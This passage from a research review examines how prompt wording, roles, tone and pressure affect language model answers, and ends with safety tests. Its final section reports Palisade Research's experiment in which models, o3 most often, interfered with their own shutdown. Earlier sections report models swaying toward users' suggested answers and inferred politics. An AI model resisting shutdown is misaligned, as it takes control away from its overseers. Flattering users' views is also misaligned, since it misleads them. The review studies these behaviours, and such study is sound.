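A model judge might change its verdict if its instructions were reworded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this in *JudgeSense* with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw an item under two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Each judge also received exact repeats of the same prompt, so the researchers could subtract how often its verdict changed without any rewording.

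Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The average loss beyond the judges' own noise was 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. The researchers had set 2 points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. After they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold.

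On the coherence task, Llama-3 8B repeated its rating for every summary when given the same instruction twice, but changed its rating for a third of the summaries when the instruction changed. A five-point scale makes small shifts visible. Reducing the ratings to "high" and "low" lowered the average loss for coherence to 7.4 points.

Subtracting the noise can also hide an effect. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of verdict $k$ under the two instructions, the expected change in agreement for one item is

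$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$$

Suppose a judge always answers YES under one instruction and answers YES 80% of the time under another. Its verdicts differ between the two instructions a fifth of the time, but the corrected loss is only 4 points because the judge also disagrees with itself under the second instruction. A noiseless judge that reversed its verdict on every fifth item would have the same disagreement rate but a loss of 20 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

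An earlier version of the benchmark shows how scoring can mislead. It put the correct candidate first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. That version was withdrawn, and the new one swaps the order of the candidates. But it hasn't been independently confirmed that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, and the tests included no OpenAI models.

These results don't overturn *Flaw or Artifact?*. The judges in JudgeSense had no answer key, and rating a summary's coherence is much harder than checking whether a model chose option C. Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's instructions the same for every template within a benchmark, so rewording the judge's prompt can't explain the stability they found. The choice of judge made a visible difference for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was 2.0 points when it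 judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The JudgeSense results are a more serious concern for studies that ask a judge which of two long answers is better, as Cao and colleagues did.

### Consistency in the models of late 2026

The strongest current models still answer some easy questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple text and image prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

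Most of that drop could occur without any sensitivity to wording. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right only 89% of the time. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the prompts form 136 families of four, and that the versions within a family can differ in objects or layout as well as wording. A model might therefore fail a variant because its picture is harder. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

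Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. This excluded the questions that all five models reliably answered, so the 85.8% also doesn't estimate reliability on easy questions in general. The team has released about a fifth of the prompts, so other researchers could compare exact repeats with versions that change only the wording.

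## Experiments on common prompting advice

The best-known tips for writing prompts are to ask for step-by-step reasoning, give examples, assign the model a role and get the tone right. Developers' guides recommend most of these, usually without data, but researchers have tested all of them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning once raised accuracy a lot, but now helps mainly on models that don't already reason. Examples still help on some tasks. Roles and tone barely affect average accuracy, though a role can noticeably change a longer answer. Most of the tests use models from 2024 or 2025 and multiple-choice questions, which are a poor measure of how useful or well written an answer is.

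### Choosing a pass mark

Generative AI Labs at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published four reports on prompting in 2025. The first, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Each model answered each question 100 times with each of four prompts, at temperature zero. The report used three pass marks, which required a model to answer a question correctly all 100 times, at least 90 times or at least 51 times.

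The choice of pass mark can decide which prompt looks better. In this invented example, the question columns give the number of right answers in 100 attempts:

| Prompt | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Passes at 100 | Passes at 90 | Passes at 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 95 | 95 | 60 | 60 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Prompt A does better at the strictest mark, the prompts tie at 90, and Prompt B does better at 51. Prompt B also has the higher average accuracy, 77.5% against 70%. Prompt A is still the better choice for a company that plans to automate only the questions a model never gets wrong, while Prompt B is better for someone who asks several times and takes the majority answer.

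Something similar happened in the Wharton data, where one prompt told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is (insert answer here)" and another left that instruction out. With GPT-4o, the instruction raised the share of questions passed by 8.6 percentage points at the strictest mark, 5.6 points at 90 and 1.5 points at 51. With GPT-4o mini, it raised the share by 12.1 points at the strictest mark and lowered it by 1.5 at 51. The differences at 51 could easily be chance. The instruction may matter more at stricter marks because a model without it is freer to write out its reasoning, which varies from run to run and sometimes leads to a different answer.

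Meincke and colleagues also say that neither model did significantly better than random guessing by the strictest standard, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly all 100 times. GPT-4o met that standard on about 30% of the questions, and they compared this with 25%, which is a guesser's success rate on a single attempt. Someone who guessed afresh each time would have practically no chance of getting even one question right 100 times in a row, so the comparison makes GPT-4o look much worse than it was.

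### Thinking step by step

Early experiments with chain-of-thought prompting found large gains. In 2022, for example, Wei and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy on school maths problems from 18% to 57%.

Later work narrowed the range of tasks thought to benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, combined results from over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found large gains mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, answering directly was almost as accurate as reasoning first, unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. An equals sign roughly indicates calculation, where a model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* reports that asking for steps can also lower performance on visual recognition, on picking up statistical patterns implicitly,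 and on classification where the pattern has exceptions.

The effect of chain-of-thought prompting also depends on the type of model. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that it slightly raised the average accuracy of models without built-in reasoning, but made their answers more variable, so they sometimes failed questions they would otherwise have got right. The prompt could therefore raise a model's average while lowering its score at a strict pass mark. Many recent models wrote out some reasoning without being asked, and the prompt changed little for them. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took 20–80% longer, according to the summary in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*.

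The most carefully controlled comparison comes from IBM. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared a direct prompt with seven techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets. Every technique faced the same questions and models, and the same software read the answers. Eight models ran without built-in reasoning and four ran with it. The table gives the change in accuracy from the direct prompt, in percentage points:

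| Technique | Eight models without reasoning | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Write similar problems first, then answer | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Devise a plan, then follow it | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Think step by step "as a reliability engineer" | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Use step-by-step inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |
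| Repeat the prompt | −1.15 | −0.39 |

(The paper subtracts in the opposite direction, so gains appear there as negative numbers.)

On the non-reasoning models, all five prompts that asked for reasoning raised scores by about four points. The differences between them were too small to matter, even between an elaborate plan and a single phrase. On the reasoning models, no prompt helped. The p-value for "think step by step" implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.1 to +0.8 points, so a benefit of much more than a point is unlikely.

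The four-point gain was measured against a direct prompt that asked for only the answer letter, which discourages a model from writing out any reasoning. Most users set no such limit, and many models would then reason without the phrase, so adding it to an ordinary question would probably help even less.

Turning on a model's built-in reasoning can improve accuracy much more than adding a phrase to the prompt. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 61.2% to 73.9%, though Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.1 points. Preet and colleagues tested both models with the direct prompt only. Their evidence that step-by-step prompts don't help reasoning models comes from two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, which are open models much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

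A scoring error could have had a larger effect than any of these techniques. When a model writes similar problems first, it also writes their answers, in the same format as its final answer. If the software had read the first answer instead of the last, that technique's score would have changed by more than 30 points, while the other techniques' scores would have changed by no more than 0.2 points. An engineer who made this mistake when copying the technique might conclude that it works very badly.

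Two narrower studies had similar results. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) compared 17 prompt styles on undergraduate thermodynamics questions and found that minimal prompts did about as well as several that structured the reasoning. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested prompts on a chemistry reasoning model, running each one eight times on 5,000 reactions and comparing the results with a fresh set of unprompted runs. Telling the model to commit to an answer, consider alternatives or think more did not raise accuracy at any of three stages of its training. Accuracy mostly fell slightly, by at most 1.03 points.

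Telling a current reasoning model to "think step by step" therefore mostly just uses more tokens. The instruction is still worth trying on a small model, or on one with reasoning switched off, if the task involves calculation or logic.

Repeating the prompt is a purer test of form because it adds no new content. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, counted 47 wins and no losses across 70 combinations of model and test. In ReasonLab, repetition lowered the accuracy of models without reasoning by 1.15 points. The text calls this loss non-significant, but the table gives a p-value of 0.017. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Leviathan and colleagues ran some multiple-choice tests with the options before the question. A model processes text in order, so a second copy of the prompt lets it process the options after the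 question. Repetition has less benefit when the question already comes first.

### Worked examples

Examples add information, so if they improve results, that is weak evidence that models are sensitive to wording. But it is useful to know whether stronger models still need examples, because Anthropic has given conflicting advice on this.

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, looked for a change over time by comparing an earlier and a later model from each of three families. The models wrote Python functions for 218 tasks, producing 19,620 outputs over three runs. The researchers dropped 23 tasks where they couldn't extract usable code from every output, which left 195. One prompt added two examples of inputs and outputs. Another, called contrastive chain-of-thought, gave two examples with sound reasoning and two in which software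 had shuffled the variables, numbers and function names to make the reasoning wrong. The table shows the average number of tasks solved per run, out of 195:

| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Right and wrong reasoning | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 90 | 88 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 85 | 90 | 81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72 | 68 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 74 | 77 | 72 |
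| Mistral 7B | 68 | 75 | 72 | 74 |
| Mistral Large | 79 | 89 | 89 | 76 |

Including two examples in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 Turbo with about eight more tasks, but GPT-4o with only two more. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models have internalised much of what such prompts used to supply. This is plausible, but the difference between the models is only about six tasks, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The explanation also doesn't fit the results for the contrastive prompt, which helped GPT-4o slightly more than it helped GPT-3.5 Turbo.

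The abstract says that Qwen models "continue to benefit substantially" from examples. This overstates the effect of plain examples, which lowered the older Qwen model's score by four tasks and raised the newer one's by fewer than two, so there was no earlier benefit to continue. Both Mistral models gained a lot, but Mistral Large has 123 billion weights and the other has 7 billion, so comparing them tests size as much as generation. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model.

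Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, found that adding examples to the prompt modestly improved the accuracy of a single model, GPT-4o mini. Across six datasets with 200 test questions each, average accuracy was 74.5% with an instruction alone and between 76.9% and 77.8% with 100 to 300 fixed examples. Picking the five examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300 gave 78.3%, with a much shorter prompt than the fixed examples required.

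The benefit varied a lot by task. On elementary maths, accuracy rose from 54.5% to as much as 66.0%. On yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, the plain instruction did best, at 90.0%. Krazius and colleagues stress that they found no significant difference between the best and second-best methods on any dataset they tested. Both methods often used examples, so this is weak evidence against using them. On a test of following directions, for instance, the comparison was between 300 examples and 100 or 200.

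### Roles on factual questions

Many guides advise giving the model a role, often called a persona, such as "You are an expert economist". Kong and colleagues reported in 2023 that role-play prompts improved reasoning, but larger tests on factual questions have mostly shown no improvement.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with open models from four families. The roles included lawyers, software engineers, mothers and friends. None did significantly better than using no role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for legal questions, scored about 0.4 points higher than mismatched ones.

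Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise a lot if someone could pick the best role for each question. Much of that gain may be luck, because a model that guessed afresh among four options for each of the 162 roles would almost certainly be right at least once. When the researchers trained software to predict the best role, most of their methods barely beat choosing one at random.

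The fourth Wharton report, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), covers six models from OpenAI and Google, including the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. The team ran each prompt 25 times on the GPQA Diamond questions and on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro. The expert prompts told the model it was a "world-class expert" in a subject. Other prompts told it that it was a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

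No expert role reliably improved accuracy on GPQA, even for questions in the expert's own field. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points. One odd result like this isn't surprising among dozens of comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, no expert role significantly improved accuracy for five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained 8.9 points with the engineering expert role. Roles that implied ignorance often lowered scores, which shows that the prompts did affect the models' answers.

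Giving a model an expert role in a field unrelated to the question can also make it refuse to answer. With such a role, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused an average of 10.56 times out of 25, typically on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

The baseline wasn't free of roles, because its system prompt began "You are a very intelligent assistant". This weakness in the design probably matters little, since the team found no evidence in the first report that removing that prompt noticeably changed average performance. In ReasonLab, too, adding "as a reliability engineer" to a step-by-step prompt brought no further gain.

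Giving a model a role changes what it writes. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with a control of 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Few other studies include such a control. Outputs varied more between personas than between paraphrases for all seven models and all five datasets. Some of the datasets asked about beliefs and values, where a different persona could reasonably give a different answer.

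In a later paper, *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) were more positive about expert personas than the Wharton team. These personas often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally lowered performance. But irrelevant details in the persona, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even on the largest models. Such details have no bearing on the right answer, so their effect is a clearer case of prompt sensitivity than the effect of expertise.

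### Roles in longer answers

Most people assign a role for tasks other than answering multiple-choice questions. They may want advice, a plan or a document in a professional's style, and the evidence for assigning a role is more favourable for these tasks.

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions with and without a role, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the answers from 1 to 5. With the best method of choosing a role, the score for expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over six criteria barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38. Because this average weights clarity and depth equally, it isn't much use to someone who cares mainly about one of them.

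Role prompts did slightly better on requests for advice, such as a question about chest pain, and worse on requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates bring down inflation. The drop in clarity is partly due to the prompts' wording, because Xiao and colleagues wrote them to encourage professional terminology. A role prompt that asked for plain language might give a different result.

The newest study uses stronger models and more realistic tasks. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned a role, and made a matching version of each without it. They also added the same checkable rules to both versions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The table shows how the role changed the scores of five of their eight models, in percentage points:

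| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

In one case, a user wanted Python code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role in the request, the answer described a generic prediction pipeline. With "as a data scientist" added, the answer included methods for rare events and a warning that giving fluids aggressively, which is standard for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

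The depth and completeness scores came from Qwen3.5-397B, which was also one of the models under test, but judges from three other companies found an effect in the same direction in a sample of 200 pairs. The gains also remained after an adjustment for answer length. The evidence for the paper's warning about unsupported facts is weaker. Scores for avoiding them changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction, and the overall decline disappeared after the adjustment for length.

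The fall in rule-following, by 17 to 30 points, is the most striking result and the hardest to explain. Software checked the rules, so a biased judge can't be responsible, and longer answers don't account for the fall either. It was larger for rules about the content of the answer than for rules about its outer structure. This is a very large effect for a few words about a role, and someone should replicate it before developers rely on its size. Until then, a developer whose software needs exact formatting has good reason to test the prompt without the role.

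The results of the two kinds of experiment are compatible, since a role can make an answer longer and deeper without giving the model knowledge it lacked. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a similar division in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. According to Ji and colleagues' summary, expert roles helped on tasks that depend on a model's alignment training and hurt on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge.

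### Politeness

Studies of politeness in prompts have reached opposite conclusions. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that rude prompts tended to lower scores on tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese, while exaggerated politeness gave no reliable benefit. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones.

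That four-point gap amounts to two questions, because the test had 50. A larger test gives less reason to think the degree of politeness matters. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten runs of GPT-4o on 570 questions for each tone. Polite, very polite and sycophantic prompts averaged 88.7%, 88.5% and 88.6%, while repeated runs in a single tone varied by one to two points.

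Impolite prompts may cost slightly more. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) estimates that an impolite prompt produces about 14 extra tokens, which cost $0.000168, or $168 per million prompts.

The first Wharton report shows that a near-zero average effect can hide large effects on individual questions. It compared a polite prompt, which began "Please answer the following question", with a commanding one, which began "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's overall results with the two prompts did not differ significantly at any pass mark. But it answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with "Please", and another 63 points less often. With 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so sampling noise can't plausibly explain either result.

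These effects cancel almost completely. The ten questions that gained most from "Please" gained 315 points between them, and the ten that lost most lost 399. Together, those twenty lower the average over all 198 questions by 0.4 points. The students' marks in *Flaw or Artifact?* showed the same pattern. Nobody has found a way to tell in advance which questions will gain, so knowing that "Please" can add 61 points is of no practical use.

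### Threats, tips and emotional appeals

Early studies of putting pressure on a model also reported improvements. EmotionPrompt, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to a request. The same year, Bsharat and colleagues published 26 principles for prompting, which include offering the model a tip and telling it that it will be penalised. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, later said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

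In its third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the Wharton team added eight messages to questions from GPQA Diamond and to 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Six were short messages that offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, or said that the answer mattered for the user's career. Of the two longer messages, one told a story about a mother's cancer treatment and the other imitated an email about shutting the model down.

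On GPQA, 5 of the 40 comparisons with the baseline were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance. All five involved Gemini models, and the effects were small. On MMLU-Pro, ten differences were significant, nine of them on Gemini models. Some of the largest were lower scores with the email prompt, because the models replied to the email and ignored the question.

The largest gain was nearly 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro with the cancer story. The expert role in that prompt may have caused the gain, rather than the emotion or the promised billion dollars. The prompt begins "You are an expert at academic questions", and in the fourth report Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that did better on MMLU-Pro with expert roles. Testing the role without the rest of the story would show whether it was responsible.

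Meincke and colleagues again report large swings on single questions, with gains of up to 36 points and losses of up to 35. These are less convincing than the swings in the first report because the team ran each prompt only 25 times. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of 14 points. If the swings come from single models, chance could easily produce a few of that size among thousands of comparisons. A user testing whether a threat helps on one question would need about 100 runs with it and 100 without to have a good chance of detecting even a 20-point effect.

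## Effects of wording on advice, opinions and safety tests

Most of the experiments so far scored answers to short questions with one right answer. Medical advice, gene rankings, political opinions and behaviour in safety tests are harder to score, so researchers usually measure how often the output changes when the prompt does. In several of these studies, though, the researchers changed the request, added a claim or revealed something about the user, so the prompts differ in more than wording.

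### Medical advice

Minor rephrasing can alter clinical advice, warns Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*. The study's results are much milder than that. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on samples of 100 medical exam questions, replacing words with synonyms (such as "pyrexia" for "fever") or rearranging sentences. The table gives the range across the five models:

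| Measure | Original | Words changed | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 98.1–99.4% | 95.7–96.3% | 93.2–94.8% |
| Valid responses that followed instructions | 97.5–99.3% | 94.9–96.7% | 90.1–95.3% |

Alkaeed defines the first row as the share of responses that were valid, but calls it accuracy in the conclusion. The first definition is more plausible, because GPT-3.5 is very unlikely to have answered 99% of these questions correctly. Neither row is a clinical error rate. For any one model, a fall from 99% to 96% on 100 questions could easily be chance, although all five models declined. Some of the edits also changed the meaning, such as one that replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

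In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in positive and negative forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" They then used a language model to classify each answer's conclusion about whether the evidence supported the treatment.

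The positive and negative versions led to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. When Yun and colleagues asked the positive question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time, so framing accounts for only about four of the 28 disagreements in every 100 pairs. Some of those four may also be noise, because the researchers didn't repeat the negative question, and its answers may vary more. Some of the pairs also differ in content, such as "My doctor says X will work for Y" and "My doctor says X won't work for Y".

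For a patient, the low agreement between repeats is the bigger problem. Doctors don't always give consistent advice either, so a comparison with them would also help. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or the language style changed but the clinical content didn't.

### Two rankings of the same genes

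In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of 127 genes whose activity might differ between lung tumours and lymph nodes. For each gene, the table listed an effect size, which measures how much the activity differed, and an adjusted p-value, which measures the strength of the statistical evidence. The models had to choose the 20 genes most likely to be real findings. Riasat ran each of two prompts ten times at temperature zero, and each model's list barely changed between runs of the same prompt.

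To compare the lists from the two prompts, Riasat used the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of 20 that share $k$ genes, it is

$$J = \frac{k}{40-k}$$

| Model | Jaccard index | Genes on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |

The prompts that Riasat introduces as semantically equivalent differ in meaning. In the first, the model has to use both effect size and p-value, while in the second it has to rank "PRIMARILY by effect size" and use the p-value only to break ties, so a careful human analyst could produce different lists too.

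Gemini may have followed the instructions. On a third prompt, worded almost exactly like the first, it chose the 20 genes with the lowest p-values. It probably sorted by p-value under the first prompt too, and by effect size under the second. Two random lists of 20 from 127 genes would share about three, so an overlap of three is expected if the two columns are unrelated. Sorting the table by each column would show whether Gemini did this.

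Claude's perfect match isn't reassuring either, because on another ranking prompt it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. The first and third prompts would test the effect of wording much better, since they differ mainly in a few formatting rules, but Riasat doesn't report how well the lists they produced matched.

The study is still a good illustration of why stable repeats don't show that a model is robust to wording. Let $Y$ be 1 if a particular gene makes the list and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w$ be the wording. The variance of $Y$ has two parts:

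$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E_w[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid w)]}_{\text{between repeats}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(E[Y \mid w])}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

Repeating a single prompt doesn't show how much the output varies between wordings. If a gene appears in all ten runs with one wording and in none with another, the variance between repeats is zero and the variance between wordings is 0.25, the largest possible value. A low temperature makes this more likely, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports the same problem for political questionnaires.

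### Changing the emphasis

Riasat's second prompt emphasised one criterion over another. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, studied emphasis deliberately, using three small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The researchers kept the sentences and the three labels fixed, but wrote prompts that drew attention to support, conflict or missing information. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

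| Emphasis | Overall accuracy | Entailments found | Contradictions found | Neutral cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 87.4% | 80.7% | 89.2% |
| Support | 83.0% | 88.0% | 69.3% | 91.6% |
| Conflict | 86.4% | 77.8% | 97.0% | 84.4% |
| Missing information | 75.4% | 75.4% | 53.6% | 97.0% |

Emphasising conflict in the prompt barely changed overall accuracy, but the model found many more contradictions and missed more entailments. This looks like a shift in the cut-off between labels, similar to the bias that Zhao and colleagues corrected in GPT-3. A developer who most wants to avoid missing contradictions might prefer this prompt.

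The label changed at least once across the four prompts for 24% of examples with Qwen3-4B and 57% with the smallest model. Kim and colleagues used a limited set of handwritten prompts and acknowledge that they still need to test paraphrases, so it is not yet clear how much of the shift comes from the emphasis and how much from the particular words. The effects were weaker on questions that required combining several facts, where the quality of Qwen's and Mistral's answers mostly changed little.

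### A wrong answer in the prompt

A wrong answer in the prompt can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) added wrong answers to spatial reasoning problems, presented either as the user's suggestion ("I think the correct answer is...") or as the model's own earlier reply. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% with the user's suggestion and 37% with the earlier reply.

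On coding problems, the drops were 45% and 36%. The researchers chose problems that each model had failed on its first attempt, so these figures apply to tasks near the limit of the model's ability and may overstate the effect on ordinary code.

The team also tested seven small open models on graduate-level science questions and found that their wrong answers often repeated the mistake in the prompt. The paper reports that over 75% of wrong answers did so, but this was true of every model only when the mistake appeared ten times. After a single suggestion from the user, the figure ranged from 35% to 89%. Random choice among the three wrong options would match the suggestion a third of the time, so the model at 35% was barely affected.

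To test opinions, Nam and colleagues asked the three commercial models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor employees. They sampled each answer 50 times. Without a suggested view, fewer than 5% of answers went against the model's usual position. The share rose to 18% when the user supported the opposite view and to 28% when the opposite view appeared as the model's own earlier answer.

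The repeats show that the change is real. But a wrong answer adds false information to the prompt, so the study measures how easily a claim sways a model rather than how sensitive the model is to wording. A user who wants an independent check shouldn't include their own answer, and someone stuck with a repeated mistake should try a new conversation.

### Political opinions

Researchers often measure a model's politics by giving it a questionnaire written for people. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option. Many models chose an answer only when the prompt demanded one, so the test partly measures how models answer when forced to choose.

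The team then tried ten near-identical questions on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, at temperature zero. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models stayed in the same quadrant of the test, but the rewording shifted each model's position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Because the paraphrases are equivalent, this is good evidence that those two models are sensitive to wording, though some of the contradictions may be sampling noise.

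The models also answered differently when the prompts asked for something like a blog post instead of a multiple-choice answer. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. Röttger and colleagues conclude that researchers should limit their claims to how a model behaves in a particular setting and avoid general claims about its values.

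A more recent Swiss study, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), supports this advice. It found that models leaned left on a policy questionnaire, but that this lean didn't predict their votes on 48 real referendums. Two models voted No on 83–94% of them, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative.

The most recent evidence comes from *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, with pairs of questions that used the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models' answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for commercial ones.

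The average for the commercial models combines very different rates. With multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The reversal rate for written answers is less certain, since for the open models it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model judged the answers.

The researchers repeated each prompt five times, and every model shifted in the predicted direction, which random noise wouldn't cause. But as they acknowledge, "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" aren't strictly equivalent, because they describe people differently. Their questions with opposing premises differ even more in meaning. A model can agree both that immigration puts pressure on public services and that it helps the economy without contradicting itself, but the multiple-choice scoring would count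 this as a shift in its politics.

Information about the user can have an even larger effect. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, added "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" to 500 survey questions. Without this line, six models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of questions. With it, the figure fell to 14–43%. Introducing the user as a university researcher instead changed the figure by no more than five points, so the drop was not simply the effect of adding a sentence.

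Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised the figure only to 85–93%. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning questioner. When the researchers gave no information about the user and asked which answer that person wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. A model's account of its assumptions may be wrong, but the result is a good reason not to treat a questionnaire as neutral just because it doesn't describe the user.

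### Shutdown tests

The same problems affect AI safety tests. In 2025, Palisade Research put models in a simulated computer environment and gave them maths problems to solve. Partway through, the models received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 30, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

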